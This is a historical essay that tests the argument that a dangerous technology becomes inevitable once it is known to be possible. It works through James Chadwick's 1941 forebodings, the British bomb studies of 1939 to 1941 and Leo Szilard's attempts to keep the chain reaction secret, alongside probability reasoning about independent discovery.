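# What scientists foresaw about the atomic bomb in 1941, and whether a dangerous technology becomes inevitable once it is known to be possible

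## Chadwick's claim and the argument it contains

James Chadwick (1891–1974), the English physicist who discovered the neutron, ran the main laboratory measurements for Britain's secret study of a uranium bomb during the Second World War. In an interview with the historian of physics Charles Weiner on 20 April 1969, published as *James Chadwick* (Weiner, 1969), he said that in the spring of 1941 he had realised a nuclear bomb was "not only possible — it was inevitable." He said the ideas could not be unique to Britain, everybody would think of them before long, and some country would act on them. He had nobody to talk to, because his chief colleagues in Liverpool, Otto Frisch and Joseph Rotblat, were not British citizens and the others were hardly more than boys. After many sleepless nights he began taking sleeping pills, and he did not think he had gone a night without them in the 28 years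 since.

The reasoning in that passage is an instance of the inevitability argument, which holds that once someone sees that a dangerous technology is possible, others will soon see it too and at least one of them will build it. Scientists and officials used this argument about the hydrogen bomb, and people now use it about artificial intelligence. If the argument is sound, a scientist or government that refuses to continue gives up a share in the result without preventing it.

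The interview needs some care as evidence of what Chadwick thought in 1941. He was 77 and knew by then that the bomb had been built and used. The American Institute of Physics, which holds the transcript, warns that memories change with time and later experience. Chadwick could not date several of the wartime meetings, and the transcript has him putting the Hiroshima explosion at about 500 tons of TNT, roughly a thirtieth of the usual modern estimate (this may be a typing error). There is better evidence that he took the bomb seriously at the time. His biographer Andrew Brown, in *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*, describes a letter of 10 May 1941 in which the Cambridge physicist G. I. Taylor answered Chadwick's question about how powerful the blast would be. The letter supports Chadwick's recollection that he thought a bomb was possible, but the recollection is the only evidence that he thought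 it inevitable. He probably remembered the mood of that spring correctly, since he dated his lifelong habit of taking sleeping pills to it.

The quotation also circulates in a shortened form. Today in Science History's *Sir James Chadwick Quotes* uses an ellipsis to skip from "inevitable" to the sleeping pills, omitting the sentences about other people and other countries. This leaves a premonition without the reasons for it, which are what matter here.

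### The physics in brief

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits into two lighter ones and releases energy along with two or three more neutrons. Those neutrons can split other nuclei, and if enough of them do, they sustain a chain reaction. A reactor holds the reaction at a steady rate, while in a bomb it grows until it blows the material apart.

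Natural uranium is almost entirely a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element whose nuclei differ in weight. Uranium-235, only 0.7% of the total, splits readily. Uranium-238 makes up nearly all the rest and prevents an explosion because it mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. One route to a bomb is therefore enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235. This is slow and costly because the two isotopes are chemically almost identical. The other route uses a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which also splits readily. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are the fissile materials, and the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction is the critical mass. If the critical mass of uranium-235 were several tonnes, no country could hope to produce enough, but if it were a few kilograms, a large industrial state might be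 able to. The measurements that convinced Chadwick helped scientists estimate the critical mass.

### Four premises and several conclusions

Chadwick's few sentences contain four premises:

1. The idea cannot stay with one group.
2. Others will reach it soon.
3. At least one of them will judge it worth the cost.
4. That one will succeed.

The first two concern knowledge. The third concerns a decision, usually by a government, and the fourth concerns engineering, money and materials. Chadwick treated the decision and the success as one when he said that some country would put the ideas into action, but later in the same interview he distinguished them. He told Weiner that Soviet physicists would quite obviously come to the same conclusion as the British. But he doubted that they had the equipment for the necessary measurements, and the war had left their country with nothing to spare, while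 the United States always had something to spare. So on Chadwick's own account, every capable physicist could have the idea and most of their countries could still be without a bomb.

People draw at least five different conclusions from these premises, often without noticing the shift from one to another. The weakest is that someone will eventually build the technology, which requires only one builder and sets no date. A stronger conclusion is that several countries will pursue it, since governments with different enemies, budgets and advisers would all have to reach the same judgement. Another is that it will come soon, which requires short delays at every stage from idea to completion. Chadwick was vague about the timing. He said both "sooner or later" and "before long", which are compatible with very different histories.

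A fourth conclusion, that nobody can change the outcome, does not follow from even a very confident forecast. Some shop in London will almost certainly open tomorrow, but shopkeepers still decide whether to open, and a government could order them to close. Similarly, a bomb might have been nearly certain given how states were likely to behave in 1941, and still have depended on their behaving that way. To show that nobody can change the outcome, one has to show that it would be the same under a wide range of choices, which is much harder than predicting the choices people will make.

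The fifth is the advice that we should therefore build it first. This needs premises about value and strategy that are unrelated to inevitability. It has to matter who comes first, possession has to give some protection against those who come later, and one's own programme must not bring rivals' programmes forward, which it may well do by alarming them or by proving that the thing works. Chadwick partly made this argument himself. He told Weiner that he had wanted the bomb finished before the war ended, partly to learn what it would do and partly because other countries would obviously take up the business. He began to say that his side would otherwise have been at a disadvantage, and then half withdrew the word. He also said that by then he and his colleagues were quite sure Germany was doing nothing on a large scale, so his case for building evidently did not depend on competition from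 Germany.

### Would others have had the idea?

There is a long literature on the premises about knowledge. It centers on independent discovery, in which two or more people reach the same idea without learning it from each other. Many writers have built on independent discovery to argue for technological determinism, the broader view that technologies arrive in roughly the same order whatever people choose. On this view, individuals affect when an invention appears and who patents it, but hardly affect the sequence. The inevitability argument is narrower, because it concerns one technology at a time and requires only one willing builder. A determinist will readily accept it, but one can also accept it for the atomic bomb and reject determinism in general.

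In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the best-known early evidence, a list of 148 cases of inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to the summary in AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, their view was that inventions are inevitable if the preconditions are in place, do not depend on a single inventor, and cannot be known in advance. The last point is a problem for anyone who, like Chadwick, wants to use the theory to make predictions. In one striking case of simultaneous invention, Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office with the telephone by a few hours on 14 February 1876, as Brian Potter recalls in a passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily (2025).

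The sociologist Robert Merton took the idea furthest. He argued in a 1961 paper that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, his word for discoveries made independently by more than one person, and that discoveries made only once need special explanation. An essay in the series *Classics in Historiography of Science* cites his example of Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist who left many of his findings unpublished. Others later made the same discoveries independently. This is good evidence because they could not have copied work that nobody had read. The example is less helpful on timing, since Cavendish had the relation now called Ohm's law in 1781, 46 years before Georg Ohm published it in 1827.

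The historian John Hedley Brooke reports that Merton regarded discoveries made by only one person as forestalled multiples, meaning that someone else would otherwise have made them. On this view, scientists' anxiety about priority suggests that they know it. Alfred Russel Wallace, for example, nearly forestalled Charles Darwin. But this answer makes the thesis hard to refute, because a discovery made once is treated as one that would have been made twice, and so also counts in the thesis's favour.

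Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, was more careful about conditions than many who cite him. He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Both conditions held for fission, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin in December 1938 and published the next month. Richard Rhodes, who wrote *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, told Kelly (2013), in *Richard Rhodes' Interview*, that if they had missed it, someone in Berkeley, Paris or Cambridge would have found it. Physicists everywhere repeated the experiment with equipment they already had and were furious with themselves. Glenn Seaborg, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on plutonium and neighbouring elements, was dejected for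 three days. Rhodes calls it simply ignorant to suppose that the scientists could have agreed to forget the discovery.

This is close to the strongest case for the first two premises, and Rhodes is probably right about fission itself. But repeating an experiment after reading about it is diffusion, the spread of an idea through publication or other channels, and is weak evidence of how soon others would have found fission unaided. Scientists also missed notable chances to discover fission before 1938. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the uranium nucleus might be breaking into large pieces. Chadwick told Weiner that he never saw her note, and Weiner replied that Enrico Fermi's group in Rome knew of it and did nothing. Chadwick and his colleague Maurice Goldhaber had themselves looked for the disintegration of uranium, but with a setup that Chadwick later called stupid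 because it hid the effect they wanted to detect. A four-year difference in when fission was discovered could have greatly affected who had a bomb in 1945, even though it would not have affected whether fission was discovered.

Chadwick leaned toward Merton's view. He told Weiner, when discussing a different problem, the forces inside the nucleus, that "people think in much the same way."

### What the lists leave out

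In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy makes a basic objection to reasoning from lists of multiples. Such lists show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often it happens, because nobody compiled them from a full count of ideas. They omit what one person found and nobody repeated, and what nobody found at all.

Attempts to count how often researchers independently make the same discovery give low figures. Clancy cites a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, in which 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but the answers imply a risk of only about 2.5% for any single project. In structural biology, where almost every team deposits its protein models in one database before publication, 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017 had independent discoverers. Disputes at the United States patent office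 over who invented something first amount to about 0.02% of the patents granted. Clancy then applies such rates to an idea that its first discoverer dropped. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2–3% per year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is between 54% and 67%.

That calculation treats all ideas alike and assumes a constant rate, and Clancy warns that neither assumption is safe. Scientists crowd around problems that look important. In the structural biology data, the most popular cluster of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being found each year, the chance that it goes unfound for twenty years drops to 12%. Clancy concludes that discovery has plenty of redundancy for central ideas and little for peripheral ones, and that the ideas most easily missed are those whose importance becomes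 clear only afterwards.

For the bomb, this correction mostly supports the determinist. After January 1939, every nuclear physicist who read the journals could see that fission was important, and many were working on it. But a bomb also needed a long series of smaller results, and some of those look more like twigs. War makes the difference greater. Clancy reports that when the First World War split the scientific world in two, citations of papers from the other side fell by 85% relative to their earlier share, and the topics on which the two sides worked drifted further apart each year. News of fission spread internationally in early 1939, but the work on which Chadwick based his judgement was done later and in secret, so there is less reason to assume that every country was keeping pace.

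An idea can also take decades to appear after everything it requires is available. In another passage that (Roughly) Daily quotes, Potter gives the example of the maser, the forerunner of the laser. Its scientific and technical components existed for decades before Charles Townes thought of combining them, and Potter suspects that such delays are common.

This evidence concerns only how people arrive at ideas. Two mathematicians can make the same discovery with little more than paper, but the American bomb programme cost about two billion dollars at the time. A list of independent discoveries therefore cannot show whether a second government would have chosen to spend that much.

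The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a principle that covers building as well as thinking. His technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is roughly that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A civilisation that collapsed or stopped research altogether would therefore not be a counterexample. The conjecture also sets no date, so it would still be true if a capability arrived centuries late and by a roundabout path. Bostrom allows that it could be false, for instance if people kept developing technology in general but never developed one particular thing they could have had. Permanent restraint over a single weapon would be such a case. The conjecture therefore gives some support to "someone will build it, eventually"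 but none to "before long", which was the part that kept Chadwick awake.

### How much depends on independence

The intuitive force of the inevitability argument comes from numbers. One country may hesitate or fail, but surely not all of them. A simple calculation makes clear what this assumes. Suppose that five states each have a 10% chance, in any given year, of starting and finishing a bomb. If the five are independent of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is

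1 − 0.9^(5 × 10) = 1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%.

Now suppose instead that all five depend on one common cause, for example a technical obstacle that is the same for everybody and that gives way in any year with a chance of 10%. Each state's own prospects are exactly what they were. But the five now succeed together or not at all, and the chance becomes

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

The other four states add nothing to the probability. Five independent states would pass the same 65% mark in two years.

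Real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. States in 1941 shared the same laws of nature, and Brown notes that fundamental questions about the feasibility of a bomb were still open that spring. If there had been one chance in five that no practical bomb was possible, the probability of someone building one could not have exceeded 80%, however many countries tried. The states also shared a body of published physics. Merton himself held that scientists far apart make the same discovery because the same social and intellectual forces act on them all. The more this common cause explains why everybody has the idea, the less we can treat their efforts as independent. Fear also makes efforts less independent, as when a government starts a programme because it suspects its enemy of having one.

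Dependence lowers the chance that at least one state builds the bomb, but raises the chance that all of them do. If each of the five states keeps working whatever the others achieve, the probability that all of them have a bomb after ten years is about 12% in the independent case and 65% in the common-cause case. Persuading one of five independent states to give up reduces the probability that at least one has a bomb by then only from 99.5% to 98.5%, which is why restraint feels futile. When all five rely on the same thing, withholding it for ten years reduces that probability from 65% to zero.

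## How British scientists came to think the bomb could be built, 1939 to 1941

In the autumn of 1939 Chadwick thought a uranium bomb impractical, and by the spring of 1941 he thought it inevitable. Most of the change came from better knowledge of one number, the fission cross-section of uranium-235. A cross-section is the target area that a nucleus in effect presents to a passing neutron, and the fission cross-section counts only the hits that split the nucleus. The larger it is, the less uranium-235 a bomb needs. Physicists measure it in barns, a unit of 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. Two physicists at Purdue University coined the name in 1942 because an area of that size was, for a nucleus, as big as a barn. The story is in Mark Chadwick (2021), *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, which compares the wartime measurements with modern ones. (Its author,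 a physicist at Los Alamos, jokes that he and James Chadwick share an ancestor if one goes back far enough.)

### Chadwick's first estimate

Edward Appleton, secretary of Britain's Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, wrote to Chadwick in the autumn of 1939 about the possibilities of fission. Chadwick told Weiner that he soon ruled out a bomb that worked with slow neutrons, the kind that split uranium-235 most easily. Such a reaction grows so slowly that the uranium heats up, expands and shuts it off. Only fast neutrons, straight from the fission that released them, could produce a real explosion.

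In October Chadwick received a paper by the Danish physicist Niels Bohr and his American colleague John Wheeler on the theory of fission. They argued that uranium-238 would not split unless the neutron had an energy of around a million electronvolts. They also quoted a measurement that Merle Tuve had made in Washington with neutrons below that energy. Chadwick could therefore attribute all the fission Tuve had seen to the rare uranium-235 in the sample, which gave that isotope a cross-section of about 0.4 barns. Maurice Pryce, his theorist at Liverpool, calculated a critical mass of nearly a ton. That much uranium-235 would have made "a hell of an explosion", Chadwick said, but nobody could expect to separate a ton of it. He told Appleton, probably in November, that neither the slow nor the fast reaction seemed very promising.

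He greatly respected Tuve as an experimenter, but the figure bothered him. It meant that only a very small fraction of the neutrons that hit a uranium-235 nucleus would split it, and he could see no reason for that. Over Christmas he decided that the matter was too important to leave alone, and on 26 December he wrote to Appleton that he would measure the cross-section himself. Appleton sent him a bag of uranium oxide, which he did not need. In January 1940, with half his staff away working on radar, he began to adapt the Liverpool cyclotron, a particle accelerator, to produce neutrons of a known energy.

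This sequence of events rests largely on Chadwick's memory. By 1969 he could no longer find Appleton's letters, and the copies of his own replies were also missing, although Margaret Gowing, who wrote the history of the British project, had quoted them in a draft. If he remembered correctly, he had asked how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need, several months before the two physicists who became famous for asking it.

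### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were refugees at the University of Birmingham. The authorities classed them as enemy aliens and let them work on nuclear physics because it seemed less sensitive than radar. Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass in 1939, without putting any numbers into it. In the Nuclear Museum's *Sir Rudolf Peierls's Interview* (1979), he recalled that he hesitated to publish it, but saw no harm after Frisch explained that, on Bohr and Wheeler's theory, a fast chain reaction was not practical in ordinary uranium. Around February 1940, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch asked what would happen if somebody had a large sample of pure uranium-235. Peierls thought this was science fiction, since people had separated isotopes only in minute quantities, and both men expected the critical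 mass to be measured in tons.

In the technical half of their secret *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) estimated the critical mass of uranium-235, the least that would sustain a chain reaction, at 600 grams. They suggested about a kilogram as a suitable size for a bomb. Nobody had measured how uranium-235 behaves under fast neutrons, so they reasoned from theory that almost every collision would cause fission and assumed a fission cross-section of 10 barns. Mark Chadwick thinks that a measurement made in Paris influenced them, although it was of all collisions in natural uranium and not of fission. They do not seem to have noticed Tuve's result, which was in the Bohr and Wheeler paper they were using. Peierls remembered telling Frisch that the bomb would be worth having even if the plant to separate the uranium-235 cost as much as a battleship.

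In the other half of the memorandum, written for officials, Frisch and Peierls said they had no information that other scientists had had the same idea. All the relevant theory was in print, so Germany might already be developing the weapon, but it was also quite possible that nobody there had realised what separating the isotopes would make possible. They therefore advised Britain to keep the idea secret in case the Germans had not had it, and to start production quickly in case they had. No shelter would protect a city, they argued, and the best reply would be a threat to retaliate in kind. This argument for building first holds even if there is only a serious chance that an enemy will build. They also warned that the bomb would kill so many civilians that it might be unsuitable for Britain to use.

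### Why so much depended on the cross-section

A neutron released inside a lump of uranium-235 either hits a nucleus or escapes through the surface. On average it travels a distance of 1/(nσ) before it causes a fission, where n is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and σ is the fission cross-section. The lump can sustain a chain reaction once its radius reaches a certain multiple of this distance, which was 0.8 in the memorandum. If σ is half as large, the radius has to be twice as large. Mass grows with the cube of the radius, so the critical mass goes up eight times:

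critical mass ∝ 1/σ³

This is exact only if every collision causes fission, as the memorandum assumed. Real nuclei also deflect neutrons without splitting, which makes the critical mass depend less steeply on σ, though it is still very sensitive to it. Chadwick's first cross-section and the one in the memorandum differ by a factor of 25, and the corresponding critical masses differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

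The modern value of the fission cross-section is about 1.2 barns, so Chadwick's starting figure was three times too low and Frisch and Peierls's was eight times too high. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) calls two of the memorandum's assumptions physically wrong: the large fission cross-section and the neglect of neutrons that scatter without causing fission. By the cube rule, correcting the cross-section alone would raise the 600 grams to about 350 kilograms. That is well above the true figure of 46 kilograms because other assumptions in the memorandum were too pessimistic and had cancelled part of the error.

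Chadwick also misremembered the memorandum, telling Weiner that Frisch and Peierls had guessed 2 barns when they had guessed 10. Two barns is close to what he and Frisch later measured, so he may have confused the guess with the result.

### The measurements and the MAUD report

The memorandum went to a committee of physicists. Peierls heard that they had just concluded that nothing could be done with uranium in wartime and were about to disband. The committee carried on and became known as the MAUD Committee, because somebody had mistaken the name of a governess, Maud, in a telegram from Bohr for a code word. Its members asked Chadwick to take charge of the experiments. He thought he had told them that he had already started, but Mark Oliphant, the head of physics at Birmingham, who was at the meeting, was surprised to learn this months later.

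Frisch made a first rough measurement at Birmingham, which gave 2.3 barns, and moved to Liverpool in the summer of 1940. The city was under air attack, and for about a week the laboratory windows blew in every night. Each morning the staff put up new cardboard and went on working. The cyclotron survived in a basement cut into solid rock. The Liverpool values ran from 2.1 barns for neutrons of about 0.35 million electronvolts to 1.5 barns at about 0.8 million. Chadwick believed in 1969 that he and Frisch had come within about one per cent of the accepted figure. Compared with the modern values in Mark Chadwick, 1.2 and 1.1 barns, their results were between a third and three-quarters too high. But they had shown that the critical mass was a matter of kilograms, which was accurate enough for a decision about a bomb. They had nearly everything they needed by April or May 1941, and Chadwick finished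 the measurements the same spring he stopped sleeping.

The committee completed its *Report by M.A.U.D. Committee on the Use of Uranium for a Bomb* (1941) in July, and Chadwick took a leading part in writing it. The table compares the report's figures with the earlier ones.

| Estimate | Fission cross-section (barns) | Critical mass of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| Chadwick, late 1939, from Tuve's measurement | 0.4 | nearly a ton |
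| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 10 | 0.6 kg |
| MAUD, July 1941, most likely | 2 | 9 kg |
| MAUD, July 1941, pessimistic | 1.5 | 43 kg |
| Modern value | 1.2 | 46 kg |

The MAUD Committee wrote that it had begun with more scepticism than belief. It now thought that a bomb with 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant producing enough for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. The damage estimate drew on a calculation G. I. Taylor had sent Chadwick in May. According to Brown, Taylor expected a 10-kilogram bomb to release as much energy as 1,000 tons of TNT but produce the blast of only 300 to 500 tons, because much of the energy would heat the air. The committee admitted one outstanding difficulty, that nobody could test the principle on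 a small scale. Even the smallest possible bomb would take a great deal of time and money, so a government would have to pay for a factory before anyone could see a bomb work.

Two remarks in the report come close to the inevitability argument. The committee wrote that its line of work would be likely to suggest itself to "any capable physicist". It also argued that even if the war ended before a bomb was ready, the effort would not be wasted unless there was complete disarmament, since no nation would risk being caught without such a decisive weapon. Frisch and Peierls had argued from the danger of a German bomb in particular, but sixteen months later the committee was generalizing about physicists and nations. Because Chadwick helped to write the report, these remarks are better evidence than his interview that he was already thinking along such lines in 1941.

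### How the report reached Washington

Britain had been exchanging uranium research with the United States since the autumn of 1940. The British sent their reports to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American government's Uranium Committee, and heard nothing back. Oliphant flew over in August 1941, mainly on radar business, and set out to learn why. The Nuclear Museum quotes him calling Briggs "inarticulate and unimpressive" and expressing dismay that Briggs had locked the reports in a safe without showing them to his committee.

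Oliphant then went to California instead of going home, a decision that Darren Holden examines in *The indiscretion of Mark Oliphant* (2018). In September he met the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer at Berkeley and told them what the British had found. This was indiscreet, because British agencies had cautioned their scientists about such exchanges, as the Australian Academy of Science's *How an Australian kick-started the American atomic bomb project* (2018) notes. Lawrence then pressed the case in Washington.

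Oliphant probably sped up a change in the American government's attitude to the bomb that had already begun, and he won over Lawrence, who became an energetic supporter. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, had received a draft of the British report in July through a liaison office in London. He had just read a disappointing American study of uranium, and the British one came from scientists whom he and President Roosevelt trusted. Bush asked the physicist Arthur Compton to lead a new review, partly to check the British results. Compton's committee, whose report the National Academy of Sciences (1941) submitted on 6 November, estimated the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms and considered success about as sure as an untried prediction could be. James Conant, Bush's deputy, later recalled that both the British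 conclusion and Lawrence's proposal to use plutonium had made the government take the bomb more seriously.

### What it took to build

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) puts American spending on the bomb from the discovery of fission to the end of August 1945 at $1.83 billion. Only about $15 million of that was spent before the autumn of 1942, when the army gave the Manhattan Project top priority. Employment peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000, nearly one in every thousand people in the country. Spending in 1944 was about 0.4% of gross domestic product.

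The project cost less than the country spent on ammunition for small arms, and the same sum would have paid for about nine days of the war. But Ord describes the uranium side of the project as larger than any previous industrial undertaking. Most of the money went on construction. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which were mainly for enrichment, took about 60% of the total, while all the scientific work took about 8%.

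The British badly underestimated the cost of the industrial work. The committee estimated that its plant would cost £5 million, or about $20 million at the wartime exchange rate. The American plant that used the method the committee recommended cost well over $400 million.

### How good were the predictions?

Some of the best-known physicists had been thinking about nuclear energy for much longer than Frisch and Peierls. Ernest Rutherford, who had taught Chadwick, doubted that anyone could put it to use. Peierls pointed out in 1979 that nearly everyone had been sceptical, and that Rutherford had died before fission was discovered. Enrico Fermi produced fission in Rome in 1934 without recognising it, and believed he had made new elements heavier than uranium. Once he knew about fission, he quickly saw that a chain reaction might be possible, an idea the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had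 had in 1933.

| Who | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rutherford, 1930s | No practical use for nuclear energy | Wrong, but he died in 1937, before anyone knew of fission |
| Fermi, 1934 and 1939 | First that he had made elements beyond uranium, later that a chain reaction might be possible | Wrong about the elements; he achieved a chain reaction himself in December 1942 |
| Bohr, 1939 (with Wheeler) | Slow neutrons split uranium-235; uranium-238 needs neutrons of about a million electronvolts | Right on both points, as later experiments confirmed |
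| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | Critical mass of 0.6 kg; separation possible in several months at best; about 10,000 tons of TNT from a 4.7 kg sphere | Critical mass about 75 times too low; over five years to the first bomb; energy within a factor of about two of both wartime bombs |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | 1,800 tons of TNT; material by the end of 1943; a £5 million plant | Hiroshima bomb about eight times as powerful; ready in mid-1945; plant more than twenty times as expensive |
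| Chadwick, 1939 and 1941 | First that a bomb needed nearly a ton, and so had little military promise; later that pure uranium-235 would almost certainly explode and that some country would build a bomb | Critical mass about twenty times too high in 1939; right in 1941 on both points |

Frisch and Peierls's energy estimate looks better in the table than it should, because it was for a sphere of 4.7 kilograms, which was far below the real critical mass and would not have exploded. *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) confirms that their figure of 10,000 tons was close to what the wartime bombs released, and adds that many copies of the memorandum misprint the energy as a hundred times greater. Mark Chadwick finds that several early estimates of the critical mass were also nearly right by luck, because errors in different quantities cancelled. In the spring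 of 1943 the Los Alamos estimate was about 60 kilograms, and the physicists there were elated when later measurements lowered it and depressed when they raised it.

### What they knew and what they were guessing

The physics was sound by the summer of 1941. The MAUD Committee's highest estimate of the critical mass was nearly five times its lowest, and Compton's highest was fifty times his lowest, but both ranges were far below the tons that had made the bomb look hopeless. In October Chadwick told two American visitors that there was a 99% chance of an explosive reaction if pure uranium-235 were available. His confidence was reasonable, and he was right to make it conditional on obtaining the pure isotope.

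The committee had much less evidence about whether governments and industry would make the material available. Its estimates of time and cost came from engineers who were scaling up a process that existed only in the laboratory, and its remark about what no nation would risk was a guess about how governments behave. In the spring of 1941 no government had committed itself to building a bomb, and the United States, the richest country, had left the subject with Briggs.

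The claim about "any capable physicist" is harder to assess. Chadwick and Pryce in Liverpool, and Frisch and Peierls in Birmingham, asked the same question within a few months of each other. The idea of a plutonium bomb also occurred independently to scientists in Britain, the United States and Germany at around the same time. But the American programme had plenty of capable physicists with access to the same journals, and according to Ord they went two years without considering a uranium-235 bomb that used fast neutrons, until the British explained it. Peierls's plausible explanation was that people do not ask what a pure isotope would do when obtaining one seems impossible, and do not work out what it would take to obtain one until they know how little they need. Somebody in America would probably have thought of it before long, but a two-year delay was significant in a war that lasted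 six years.

The British also helped to make their own prediction come true. They were afraid that another country would build the bomb, so they did the calculations, told the Americans, and gave Bush much of his reason for acting. The Department of Energy says that British discussions of the MAUD report probably first alerted Soviet intelligence to the work. Because the American decision depended partly on the British one, the American bomb is poor evidence that several countries would have independently made the same decision. The United States might well have gone ahead anyway, given Lawrence's interest in plutonium. But its first bombs were ready only weeks before the war ended. If the British had kept quiet, or had trusted Tuve's number, the Americans might have had to decide in peacetime whether to finish them.

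## Szilard's attempt to keep the chain reaction secret, 1933 to 1940

Chadwick's first premise was that the idea of a bomb could not stay with one group. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who fled Berlin in 1933, spent much of the next seven years trying to keep it within one. In London that autumn he read that Rutherford had called talk of large-scale atomic energy "moonshine". While crossing a street soon afterwards, he realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. He knew of no such element, but he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and he took the possibility seriously enough to move into nuclear physics, where he had never worked.

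### An idea that hardly anyone had

In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, calls a patent the only means of control then open to a scientist. Alex Wellerstein, who studies nuclear secrecy, told Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that he thinks Szilard wanted to interest the British in paying for research, and never expected a patent to stop the Germans. Szilard's own recollection supports the secrecy explanation, but he may well have had both aims. Grace studied his efforts at length for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her conclusions, says the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's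 attention.

In 1935 Szilard proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists showed little enthusiasm. Weart says they thought the chain reaction unworkable, suspected Szilard of patenting it for money, and considered secrecy contrary to science. Szilard complained that action would seem premature to many people until it was too late.

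The sceptics were right about the physics as it was then known. Wellerstein points out that the patent described what could be done if a neutron set off a process that released more neutrons, and no experiment had shown such a process. Szilard first suspected beryllium, because an incorrect published value for the mass of helium made beryllium look unstable. He then wanted to test all 92 elements, but could not raise the £2,000 he thought this would cost. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* reports that he was later glad not to have begun the search in Britain, since it might have given Germany the bomb first. The search might also have failed, since even Fermi had missed fission, and Wellerstein does not think Szilard was an especially clever experimenter. On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty that he could not make the process work and that the patent should be withdrawn. Hahn and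 Strassmann found fission that same month, and five weeks after writing the letter Szilard cancelled it by telegram.

The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea independently in 1934. According to Ord, he mentioned it to Peierls but published nothing and made little of it. For about five years, Szilard and Landau were the only people who had come up with the neutron chain reaction, but Szilard's precautions had little to do with that. Szilard had described the idea to several British physicists, including Patrick Blackett, who told him that he might have better luck with such fantastic ideas in Russia. Those who heard the idea did not take it up because nobody could say which element would sustain a chain reaction.

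Fission provided the missing process. Ord reports that after the news became public in January 1939, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris all saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Only two people had thought of it in the previous 280 weeks or so, so the news raised the rate about four hundred times. These numbers are tiny and leave out anyone who had the idea and told nobody, but they show how badly a constant yearly chance of discovery, like the one Clancy used for his estimates, can fit a particular idea.

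The three men reached the idea separately, but they all depended on the news of fission from Berlin. Anyone who wanted to keep the idea of a chain reaction from spreading would have had to withhold the discovery of fission, and to know beforehand why it mattered. Szilard would have seen immediately why Hahn and Strassmann might delay publishing, but he was in America and heard about fission from a colleague in January 1939.

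### The campaign of 1939

Szilard then spent at least a week in bed with a fever. By the time he reached Fermi, who had just moved to Columbia University in New York, Fermi had already talked about chain reactions at a private meeting in Washington. Fermi answered the request for secrecy with "Nuts!" He thought there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Szilard later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

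Physicists needed to know how many neutrons each fission released, because a chain reaction continues only if each fission causes, on average, at least one more. If each fission releases ν neutrons, at least a fraction 1/ν of them must cause another fission, and the rest can escape or be absorbed by other nuclei. The required fraction is half if each fission releases two neutrons, and about 29% if it releases 3.5.

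On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that neutrons from fission might make bombs possible. He added that physicists in New York were considering whether to withhold publication, and he promised to cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris that he was working on fission, but he didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable. Lew Kowarski, who worked with Joliot-Curie, recalled that they assumed the idea had been abandoned: "We simply published." Their note in *Nature* on 18 March reported that fission did release neutrons.

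By then the Columbia physicists had found the neutrons too. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, wanted to stop publication. Fermi disagreed, but said that this was a democracy and he would abide by the majority. He arranged for the journal to be asked to wait. Then they heard about the French note, and Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that the number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished. He argued that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot-Curie would have to do the same, because otherwise they would see his results without him seeing theirs.

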